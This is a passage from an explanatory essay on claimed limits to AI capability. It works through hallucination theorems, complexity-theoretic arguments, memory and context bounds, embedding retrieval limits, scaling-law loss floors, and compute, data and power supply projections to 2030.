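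Declining to answer reduces false statements but doesn't produce more right answers. Anyone who claims a ceiling on capability therefore has to state how "I don't know" is scored. Kalai and colleagues suggest penalties based on a stated confidence threshold. For example, if a right answer scores one point, declining scores zero and a wrong answer loses nine, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure.

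### Infinitely many errors at less than one in a million

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove a stronger theorem than Xu and colleagues. They show that there is a single set of correct answers for which every computable model errs on infinitely many questions. They also ask how likely these errors are, since an infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability.

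Take a solver that multiplies numbers of up to 20 digits perfectly and gets every longer product wrong. It fails on infinitely many inputs. Suppose that both numbers in a question have the same length, and that the probability of a length of k digits is (1/2)^k: half the questions have one digit, a quarter have two, and so on. The solver's error rate is

(1/2)^21 + (1/2)^22 + (1/2)^23 + … = (1/2)^20 = 1/1,048,576 ≈ 0.00000095

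The solver makes fewer than one error in a million questions. Extending it to 30 digits would reduce the rate to fewer than one in a billion, though it would still fail on infinitely many inputs.

The result depends on the distribution. If the probability of length k is 1/(k(k+1)) instead, long numbers are much more common, and the same solver fails on 1 question in 21, or 4.8%. To get below one error in a million, it would have to handle numbers with a million digits. If an opponent chooses the questions, they can all have 21 digits, and the error rate is then 100%.

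The general proof by Suzuki and colleagues holds whatever the correct answers are and however the questions are distributed, but it requires an enormous amount of error-free training data. Their method memorises answers to all sufficiently short questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10^28 possible strings of 20 characters, so nobody could build such a system for ordinary language. They also show that no method could manage with much less data without further assumptions about language. Their theorem shows that a system can make infinitely many errors and still have a low error rate, but it provides no evidence that real models will become reliable.

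Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, also objects that the hallucination theorems prove that failures exist without giving their rate. He proposes a ceiling that can be calculated for a particular task:

reliability ceiling = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output before seeing the input, and I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty the input removes. If four answers are equally likely and the prompt rules out two of them, it removes one of the two bits of uncertainty, so the ceiling is 50%. A person who reads the same prompt has the same ceiling, and adding a document that settles the question raises it to 100%. This measure differs from accuracy. If a prompt contains no information about a yes-or-no answer, the ceiling is 0%, but a guess is still right half the time.

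### Learning human behaviour from examples

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a claim directly about human-level AI. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any machine-learning method, present or future, and has perfect data about what people do in different situations. Their argument has five steps:

1. Human behaviour comes from some computation, so a program that reproduces it exists.
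2. Dr. Ingenia samples pairs of situations and behaviours, and looks for a program of limited length that behaves like a person.
3. The program only has to choose human behaviours somewhat more often than chance would, and the method only has to find it with some reasonable probability.
4. Even this task is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in a practical amount of time as situations become more complex.
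5. So any AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be like a human mind.

Step 4 depends on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which researchers believe has no fast solution. Given sample inputs labeled 0 or 1, the task is to decide whether a short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method that worked on any data, she could run it on some of the samples and test the resulting program on new ones. A perfect program would exist if the predictions were good, but not if they were at chance level, so her method would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly.

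In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) points out that the argument relies too heavily on the word "any". Steps 1 and 2 are about human behaviour, but the proof of step 4 requires a method that can learn from every distribution a fast program can sample. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on the distributions in Perfect-vs-Chance.

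To show the problem, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The same proof would then show that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, even though neural networks have done this since 2012. It would even apply to learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint.

A defender of the proof could reply that human behaviour includes very hard cases, because people can carry out algorithms, including encryption algorithms. Guerzhoy answers that people usually do this with pen and paper, and that learning may become much easier if the data include the written steps. Nobody has shown that unlearnable cases make up an important part of human behaviour. To repair the proof, someone would need to describe the distribution of human behaviour mathematically and prove that it is hard to learn.

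Children also acquire human behaviour partly from examples. Evolution gives them a head start, but engineers can give a network one too by choosing an architecture that suits the data, as they did for images. Guerzhoy agrees that no one has proved human-like AI is achievable, so his objection leaves the question open.

### What NP-hardness rules out

Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as NP-hardness. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast program can check a proposed proof that the answer is yes, where "fast" means in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for everything in NP. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast method, but nobody has proved this.

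NP-hardness concerns solving every instance of a problem exactly. A standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. With 100 true-or-false variables, there are about 1.3 × 10^30 combinations to try. But if each condition involves at most two variables, a fast method solves every case. Guerzhoy compares the intractability argument to calling one particular satisfiability problem hard because the general problem is NP-hard.

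Subset sum, which asks whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a target, is also NP-hard. Xu and colleagues say all existing models must hallucinate on it if P and NP differ. But the hard instances have very large numbers. For 100 positive numbers and a target of 10,000, a program can find the answer in about a million steps by recording which totals it can reach.

Approximate answers can also be easy to find. Suppose each condition in a satisfiability problem involves three different variables and fails for only one of their eight combinations of values. Setting each variable by coin toss satisfies seven-eighths of the conditions on average. But guaranteeing any fixed improvement on seven-eighths is still NP-hard, even when all the conditions can be satisfied at once.

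Accepting approximate answers is not enough to get around the van Rooij proof, because step 3 already requires very little. The argument is open to challenge on the typical case, because the theorem shows that some distributions are hard but not that human behaviour is one of them.

### What the theorems still exclude

These results are good grounds for rejecting a promise that an AI system will be perfect or universal. No learner is best on every possible problem, no program is right under every possible definition of the truth, and, if P and NP differ, no fast program solves every satisfiability problem. But these results don't limit AI to human level or below, because people cannot do these things either.

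A theorem could place a ceiling on AI capability below human level if it relied on a restriction that applies to the machine but not to people. The limits on a single forward pass are an example, since a person can use paper, but they no longer apply once the model can write out its working.

Xu and colleagues also conclude that language models should not make safety-critical decisions without human control or other external aids. That may be good advice, but their theorem is a poor reason for it, since the same proof would also disqualify the human supervisors. The case for supervision depends on how often a model errs in the situations it will face, how much harm those errors would do, and whether the supervisor would catch them.

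## Deriving a limit from memory

A memory of b bits has only 2^b possible states. A system that has to tell more than 2^b cases apart using that memory alone will confuse some of them, however well it is trained. This counting argument doesn't rely on any conjecture, and unlike most of the theorems in the last two sections, it gives a numerical limit for a particular system.

To apply a memory limit, one compares the number of bits a task requires with the number available. Ten random digits contain log₂(10^10) = 33.2 bits, so a memory of 33.2 million bits can hold at most about a million random ten-digit phone numbers. The harder part is deciding which memory the system has to rely on. A language model stores what it learned in training in its parameters and what it has read of the current text in its working state. Many systems also use a search index, which represents documents as lists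 of numbers.

### Facts in the parameters

Most current models store each parameter in 16 bits, so such a model with P parameters can hold at most 16P bits, though trained models hold far less.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained GPT-2-style models on biographies of invented people. A program picked each person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender at random from lists of known length. There are 2.1 × 10^14 possible combinations, so one person's details amount to 47.6 bits. The probability a model assigns to the true details shows how many of those bits it has learned. For example, guessing uniformly among 100 possible majors leaves 6.6 bits of uncertainty. If the model gives the right major a probability of 1/4, 2 bits remain, so it has learned 4.6 bits.

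The best models, at sizes from 1 million to 500 million parameters, stored between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were useless text, capacity for facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used random strings instead. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. Random strings have no pattern, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The researchers trained each model on larger and larger sets until the total number of memorised bits stopped rising. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at 25.1 million bits, or about 36,000 strings. Models with up to 20 million parameters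 typically held 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

### Why one figure is 2 and the other 3.6

Much of the difference comes from the method of counting. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) applied both methods to the same 16-bit models, and the random-string method gave results 1.55 to 2.13 times as high. The ratio of 3.6 to 2 is 1.8, which is within that range. One likely reason is that a model trained on biographies also has to learn how the sentences are worded, but Allen-Zhu and Li count only the names and details.

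The amount of repetition also differs. Morris and colleagues trained their models for a million steps, with 2,048 strings per step, so a model trained on 36,000 strings processed each one about 57,000 times.

Neither figure holds for all models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter from a similar test on another family of small transformers. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a lower bound of 2.00 bits per parameter for an adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained on top of a fixed model.

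The other measurements are lower bounds too, because a better-trained model might store more. For example, Paudel and Sheshappanavar trained models whose main parameters can take only three values, which limits each of these parameters to log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. With a standard training schedule, a 50-million-parameter version stored 6% as much as its 16-bit counterpart. It had learned more earlier in training and then lost most of it. Changing the schedule for the size of the training steps raised its measured capacity 4.3 times, so the 6% was an observed plateau and is weak evidence of how much three-valued parameters can hold.

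### The sum for a trillion parameters

For a model with 10^12 parameters, the estimate from Morris and colleagues gives 3.6 × 10^12 bits, or 450 gigabytes. The table compares this with the results of other assumptions. The last column leaves out the names that go with the phone numbers.

| Assumption | Bits per parameter | Total | Random ten-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every bit of a 16-bit parameter holds data | 16 | 2,000 GB | 480 billion |
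| Random strings | 3.6 | 450 GB | 108 billion |
| Facts with 1,000 exposures | 2 | 250 GB | 60 billion |
| Facts with 100 exposures | 1 | 125 GB | 30 billion |

Only the first row is an upper bound. The others are extrapolations to a trillion parameters, which is 2,000 times the size of the largest model in Allen-Zhu and Li's main experiments and 50,000 times the size of the largest in the random-string tests.

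Whether 450 gigabytes is a lot depends on what the model has to store. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would take up less than 1% of a trillion-parameter model even at 2 bits per parameter. They counted the words (about 20 billion), but the number of bits is their judgement. Storing text word for word takes far more room. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can store 3.6 gigabytes, so it could not hold that text even compressed a hundredfold.

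### Mistaking a bound on facts for a bound on reasoning

A model can give correct answers that it has not stored, and the most serious error with these figures is to overlook this. After stepwise training, GPT-2 Small multiplied nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy. There are 8.1 × 10^17 pairs of nine-digit numbers, and a table of their products would take about 5 × 10^19 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, GPT-2 Small can hold about 420 million bits, enough for one product in 100 billion.

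The bit count applies only to information that has no shorter description. A model has to store a random phone number in full, but it can compute the product of any two nine-digit numbers with a short procedure, so once it has learned the procedure it doesn't need to store a table of products.

Reusing a model's layers, called looping, can improve its reasoning without increasing how much it stores. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that looping left storage at about 2 bits per parameter but made models much better at combining facts and answering questions that take several steps. Their looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks.

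Full-sized models show a similar pattern. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 open-weight models on factual questions of increasing obscurity and found that accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Newer models did no better on these questions than older ones of the same size, although small models have improved quickly on reasoning benchmarks. Part of the link with size comes from how the questions were selected, because Li dropped any question that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right. It is harder to explain the lack of improvement over time by this selection.

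Memory can still limit reasoning indirectly. A model that reasons well about symptoms may miss a rare disease because it has no record of that disease.

With a search tool or a folder of files, a model is no longer limited to the facts it has memorized, because it needs to store only enough to find the right document and use it. The limit still applies to what the model can recall without them. A model with 10^12 parameters cannot recall 500 billion random phone numbers, but that doesn't limit a product that can look them up on a disk.

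### Copying with a fixed working state

A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and updates a working state of fixed size. State-space models such as Mamba, a newer alternative to the transformer, also have a fixed state. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove that no such model can copy arbitrarily long strings:

1. Once the model has read the string, everything it writes depends on its state alone.
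2. A state of m bits has 2^m possible values, so the model can produce at most 2^m different copies.
3. With D possible tokens, there are D^L strings of length L.
4. So on random strings, accuracy cannot exceed 2^m / D^L.

Suppose the state consists of 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each, and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. A random token contains 15.6 bits, so the state can hold 2,050 of them. At 2,051 tokens, the maximum accuracy is about 1 in 42,000, and each further token divides it by 50,000. Ordinary text is more predictable than random tokens, so a model could compress it and copy a longer passage.

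Chain of thought doesn't overcome this memory limit, though it does overcome the depth limit of a single forward pass. The model computes the chain from the same state, so the chain cannot recover information that the state has lost.

A transformer can copy because it keeps a record of every token it has read. Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that finds where the last n tokens appeared earlier and outputs the token that followed them. This method can fail only if the string contains the same n tokens twice. In a string of 1,000 random letters, the chance that any sequence of 8 letters repeats (n = 8) is below 1 in 200,000.

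A standard transformer needs more memory as the text gets longer, because each layer stores two vectors for every token. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, so it stores 2 × 12 × 768 = 18,432 numbers per token, or about 37 kilobytes at 16 bits each. Its full window of 1,024 tokens takes 38 megabytes. A model of the same shape that could read a million tokens would need 37 gigabytes, about 160 times as much as its parameters take. Many newer models share these vectors between attention heads, which reduces the memory per token, but the total still grows with the text.

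In practice, state-space models fail to copy texts much shorter than their state could hold. Jelassi and colleagues gave a phone book to Mamba models and to Pythia models, which are transformers, and asked for one person's number. When the book had 70 or more entries, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. The larger Mamba models had not learned to store the text in a form they could use. The counting argument does not explain their failure, because their state had enough bits to hold such texts.

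Changing the order of the task can remove the difficulty. In another experiment, the models had to find a given sequence in a string and output what followed it. State-space models did poorly on longer strings when the sequence to look for came after the string. When it came first, they could ignore everything that didn't match, and they handled strings much longer than those in training. Since the system is the same in both cases, anyone making a claim about its limits has to specify whether the question comes before or after the text. Letting the model reread the text or adding attention layers to the model also lifts the bound, but either change makes it a different system.

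### Advertised and effective context length

A context window is the number of tokens a system accepts at once. It limits how much text the system can consult without outside help. If a phone-book entry takes 12 tokens, a window of a million tokens holds about 83,000 entries.

A system's effective length is the longest text at which it still reaches a stated success rate on a stated task. It has to be measured because the advertised context window doesn't specify accuracy at any length. Testers keep the task fixed, lengthen the text, and record where accuracy falls below the required rate.

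The two lengths can differ in either direction. Jelassi and colleagues trained models to copy strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. Mamba has no built-in maximum length, but its accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded the training lengths. A transformer with a special way of marking positions stayed almost perfect up to 1,000 tokens, beyond its context window during training. Transformers with RoPE, a widely used way of marking positions, did much worse on long strings than some alternatives.

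These were small models on an artificial task, so the lengths don't carry over to current products. Effective length also varies by task, and a model that can find one phone number in a long text may fail to compare all the phone numbers in it. A ceiling derived from an advertised context window is therefore only a limit on how much text fits.

If the text is too long, the system can keep it in files and read it in parts. The limit then depends on how well the system chooses what to read and what notes to take, so a claim about the limit has to be about the whole system rather than the model alone.

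### Search with one vector per document

Many search systems use an embedding model, which turns each document and each query into a vector of d numbers. The system scores each document by multiplying its numbers by the query's corresponding numbers and adding the results, then returns the k documents with the highest scores.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, calculate how large d has to be if every possible set of k documents must be the result of some query. They require a gap of at least 2γ between the scores of the documents returned and all the others. For n documents, the bound is

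d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. Each of these sets needs its own query vector. Because of the required gap, any two of these query vectors are at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them do not overlap. All the balls fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ, which has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them.

With a million documents and γ = 0.1, returning every possible pair takes at least 12 dimensions, every set of 100 takes at least 425, and every set of 1,000 takes at least 3,296. Web-scale search generally uses fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest research models use about 4,096.

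The bound assumes that the system must be able to return every one of these sets, though users may never ask for most of them. It also assumes a minimum gap between scores. If scores were exact and any gap would do, four dimensions would be enough to return every pair from a collection of any size, with the documents placed along the curve (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t). So the bound limits what vectors can do when scores are noisy or rounded.

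Weller and colleagues also optimised the vectors directly, without any text, which they present as the best case for any embedding model. Returning every pair from 100 documents took more than 18 dimensions. Extending the trend, they estimate that 1,024 dimensions would be enough for 4 million documents and 4,096 for 250 million. But four dimensions are enough in principle to return every pair, so these figures depend on the training method and do not prove a limit.

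### The LIMIT test

To test real embedding models, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things that an invented person likes, and 1,000 queries of the form "Who likes X?". Each query has two correct documents. All the correct documents come from a group of 46, because 46 documents form 1,035 pairs, just enough to give each query a different pair.

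The best embedding models had trouble getting even 20% of the correct documents into their top 100 results. On a smaller version with only the 46 documents, the best model's top two results included less than 60% of the correct documents. Training a model on similar examples barely helped, so unfamiliar material was not the main problem. Models with more dimensions did better, which fits the theory.

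But the bound is far too weak to explain these scores. With γ = 0.1, returning 1,000 different pairs requires at least three dimensions, and directly optimised vectors solved the small version with 12, while the models had 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that the failures on the small version suggest other weaknesses. LIMIT therefore shows that current embedding models do badly on a simple task, but not that they have reached the limit set by their dimension.

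Other designs avoid the bound. BM25, a keyword method that in effect uses a very long vector with an entry for each word, scored almost perfectly on LIMIT. Its score on the small version fell by more than 89% when the researchers replaced the items in the documents with synonyms. A model with several vectors per document did far better than the single-vector models but still fell well short of solving the task. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries in one prompt and answered every query correctly.

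A claim that "vector search cannot return every set of documents" has to specify that each document has one vector, how many dimensions the vectors have, and the gap between scores. The claim does not cover a language model that reads the documents itself. But if that model receives only the top 100 results of a vector search, it can't recover a document the search missed unless it can search again with a different query.

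## Projecting limits from training data and computing power

A supply limit, set by the available text, chips and electricity, applies to every model that anyone could train by a given date, whereas the memory limits in the previous section apply to a model of known size. To project a supply limit, a forecaster estimates how much of the scarce input there will be, calculates the best model it could produce, and works out what that model could do.

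### The scaling law

The calculation usually starts from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of −ln p over the tokens in a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 0.69.

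Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this law to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five letters are constants that the fit supplies.

- E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have. Nobody can be sure what follows "My sister's name is", so people cannot get below E either.
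- A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters. Even with perfect training, a model of limited size falls short of the perfect predictor. With a = 0.34, doubling the parameters removes about a fifth of this term.
- B/D^b is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text.

The law was originally meant to divide a computing budget between model size (N) and training data (D), since training takes about 6ND FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, which was four times as large and had used the same amount of compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms that the advice on dividing the budget is robust. Using the law to find a floor on loss, and hence a ceiling on performance, is a much more demanding use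 of it.

### Working out the floor

Suppose that usable text runs out at 3 × 10^14 tokens, which is 600 times the largest training set behind the law. If the model can grow without limit, A/N^a shrinks to zero and the remaining loss is E + B/D^b. With the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, the calculation is:

1. D^b = (3 × 10^14)^0.2849 ≈ 13,300.
2. B/D^b = 410.7 / 13,300 ≈ 0.031.
3. E + B/D^b = 1.693 + 0.031 = 1.724.

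Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training results from the colours of the points in a published chart and fitted the same formula to them, which gave a second set of constants.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| b | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Data term at 3 × 10^14 tokens | 0.031 | 0.011 |
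| Floor with unlimited model size | 1.724 | 1.828 |
| Predicted loss of Chinchilla | 1.921 | 1.974 |

The two floors differ by 0.104, more than three times the larger data term. An error in the estimate of the text supply would matter much less, because having only a tenth as much text would raise each floor by at most 0.03.

The second set fits the recovered data better because the original team's code averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up, which made the fitting program stop too early. The original paper also rounds b to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13% at 10^11 tokens.

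But the refit's estimate of the floor, E, is still uncertain. It has a standard error of 0.03, which gives a 95% range of about 1.76 to 1.88. The width of that range is about four times the larger data term.

The standard error also leaves out some sources of error. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for other constants that fit the results at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When they extrapolated to 300 times the largest training compute in each set, equally good fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Poor optimisation explains only part of this difference. On artificial data, estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible match still differed 75-fold.

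*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the original runs well when fitted to all of them, but when fitted only to the smaller runs, it predicts the larger ones less accurately as the gap in compute grows.

The irreducible loss, E, also depends on the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the law to C4, a collection of web pages, and its constants give an E of about 1.87. Anyone who quotes an irreducible loss should therefore say which text it was estimated on.

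### Why a floor on loss is not a ceiling on capability

Even if we knew the floor exactly, we could not tell from it which tasks a model could do. By the two fits above, Chinchilla's loss should be only 0.03 to 0.05 lower than Gopher's. Chinchilla averaged 67.5% on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, more than seven points higher than Gopher, but it scored lower on college mathematics, with 32% against Gopher's 37%.

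Loss is a poor guide to capability because it averages over every token, while success at a task can depend on very few of them. Suppose that one token in a thousand determines whether a piece of reasoning is correct. A model that raises the probability of the right token from 10% to 90% in those places lowers its loss on those tokens by ln 9, or about 2.2. Averaged over the whole text, the improvement is only 0.0022, far too small to show up in any of the calculations above.

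The law also covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It does not account for changes in later training, chain of thought or tools, and GPT-2 Small's multiplication showed how much such changes can matter.

The loss floor implies only that pre-training on 3 × 10^14 tokens of similar text will not bring the loss below about 1.8, if the scaling law holds at that scale. Estimating a limit on a capability such as writing software would also require measurements that link loss to performance on software tasks, and those would come from models whose loss is well above that floor.

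### Limits to 2030 as researchers saw them in 2024

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues published an influential study of supply limits, *Will we run out of data?*, in 2022 and updated it in 2024. They estimated that training sets would reach the size of the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued, or slightly earlier if developers overtrained their models, which means using more text than is optimal for the compute.

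That forecast is for when developers will have used the stock once, and progress could continue after that. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that synthetic data, learning from other fields with plentiful data, and more efficient use of data might support further progress. Developers can also repeat text. Chinchilla's training already went through Wikipedia 3.4 times. Hoffmann and colleagues claim that their scaling results apply to other datasets only when models are trained on the text no more than once, so their scaling law is a poor guide to how much repetition helps.

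In the other study, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, examined whether the compute used for the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold each year. It considered four constraints: electric power, chip manufacturing, data and what it calls the latency wall.

The latency wall exists because training proceeds in steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of text and then adjusts its parameters. The next step can't begin until the adjustment is done, so more chips can handle a larger batch but can't run the steps at the same time. For example, if each batch holds 60 million tokens and each step takes at least two seconds, a run on 3 × 10^14 tokens would need 5 million steps and take at least about 116 days, however many chips the developer owns.

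Epoch concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. The Decoder reported that this is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, roughly the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Power and chip production were the biggest obstacles.

Comparing a future increase in compute with a past one gives only a rough projection of capability, but it avoids the problem with loss. Toby Ord's October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* puts each jump between GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 at about 100 times the pre-training compute. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. An increase to 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 400-fold, or about 1.3 such jumps. By this measure, the supply limits of 2024 leave room before 2030 for one more advance like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and part of another, from additional training compute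 alone.

Text could run short sooner. One of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods pairs 292 trillion tokens with a model of 10 trillion parameters, which would take 1.75 × 10^28 FLOP to train, only 35 times the training compute of Grok 4. A developer who used 2 × 10^29 FLOP on 3 × 10^14 tokens would have a model of 110 trillion parameters. Under either set of constants, its predicted loss would be within 0.01 of the lowest the scaling law allows for that much text, so a larger model would gain almost nothing.

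### How fast computing power has grown since

The projected date depends heavily on which growth rate the forecaster extends. The table starts from Grok 4's release in July 2025 and shows when a training run would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP.

| Yearly growth | What has grown at this rate | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 5x | Training compute of frontier language models since 2020 | Early 2029 |
| 4x | Training compute, as Epoch assumed in 2024 | Late 2029 |
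| 3.3x | Computing capacity of the largest single site since August 2024 | Mid-2030 |
| 2.5x | Computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter since 2024 | Early 2032 |

The first rate comes from Epoch AI, which gives a 90% range of 4x to 6x. The third follows from Epoch AI's finding that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months. Epoch AI reports that the last rate has fallen from about 6x in 2023 and shows some signs of slowing further, though these signs are not statistically significant.

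Training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while, because a developer can use a larger share of the chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Taking all of it would multiply their compute by five at most, and they could do this only once.

Electricity supply has not stopped the growth of AI computing so far. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems had doubled every nine months. If the trend continued, the leading system of June 2030 would need 2 million chips and 9 gigawatts of power and would cost $200 billion, as PYMNTS reported in *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. In a joint paper with the electricity research institute EPRI, Epoch AI expects the largest training runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. Amazon's data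 centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle has about 1.1 gigawatts, and that capacity would have to double two to four times to power such a run at a single site. Developers could also spread the run over several sites.

Construction time may become a tighter limit. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that xAI finished its 300-megawatt Colossus site in 122 days, but one to two years is more typical. A site ten times as powerful takes one to three years, and Meta's Hyperion is likely to take four or five. If each tenfold increase had to wait for the previous one, an 18-month wait would allow growth of 4.6x a year, and a three-year wait would allow 2.2x. The largest single site is growing 3.3x a year, which is between those two rates.

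Money is another possible constraint. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold each year, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle is on course to exceed their operating cash flow during 2026, after which they would need reserves or outside finance to keep up the pace. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still describes growth as feasible to the end of the decade, but lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

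All of these are limits on what the industry can build by a certain date, and they lie far below what physics allows.

### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Developers have found ways around the shortage of human text, though these have drawbacks. One is synthetic data, which is text produced by a program or another model. In distillation, for example, a small model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a large one. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives this as one reason small models catch up with older large ones, but adds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle. Distillation shows that synthetic text can pass on an ability, but not that it can make the best models more capable.

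There is a better case that reinforcement learning can do that. The model attempts a task many times, a program checks the results, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This needs no human text beyond the tasks themselves, and Ord notes that in other fields it has taken systems well past human level. But he estimates that a model gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP from reinforcement learning as from predicting text. A developer who replaces text with reinforcement learning is therefore short of compute instead of data, and also needs a supply of tasks that a program can mark.

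### Why these limits move

Better algorithms get the same result from less compute, so a limit in FLOP is not a fixed limit on capability. Estimates of this gain range from about 3x to 60x a year. A capability that would require 2 × 10^29 FLOP with present methods would require 7 × 10^27 after three years of improvement at 3x a year. At 60x, it would require 9 × 10^23, not much more than the compute used to train Chinchilla, a model from 2022. The uncertainty about algorithms is thus far greater than the uncertainty about chips or power, and a projection to 2030 that leaves algorithms out covers only hardware.

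Falling prices are separate evidence of the same trend, although they also reflect cheaper chips and competition. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen very quickly, even though record scores have often required more costly models. Epoch AI puts the yearly fall at 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the level of performance. Its later estimate, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, is lower, at 5-fold to 10-fold.

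One example behind the later estimate is FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the cost of reaching that score fell only about threefold, a rate equivalent to 5x a year.

Limits also move when developers shift computing power from training to inference. Epoch AI estimates that AI's electricity demand is split about equally among training, experiments and inference. A chip used to answer questions does not add to the next training run, but it can improve the answers by letting a model compute for longer.

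Memory chips matter more for this kind of work, because a model's parameters and the working state of every conversation have to be stored close to the processor. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million copies of a frontier model at once, or billions of copies of efficient open models. This limits how many copies can work at the same time, not what one copy can do. But users can get better answers by running several copies on the same problem, and if they ran 100 copies on every problem, the lower estimate would fall to 330,000 problems at a time.

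Demand may reach that limit before supply catches up. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts a shortage that will raise the price of the best models and push everyday users to smaller ones. Efficiency is improving here too. By Epoch AI's measure, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6x.

### Ord's case for a slowdown

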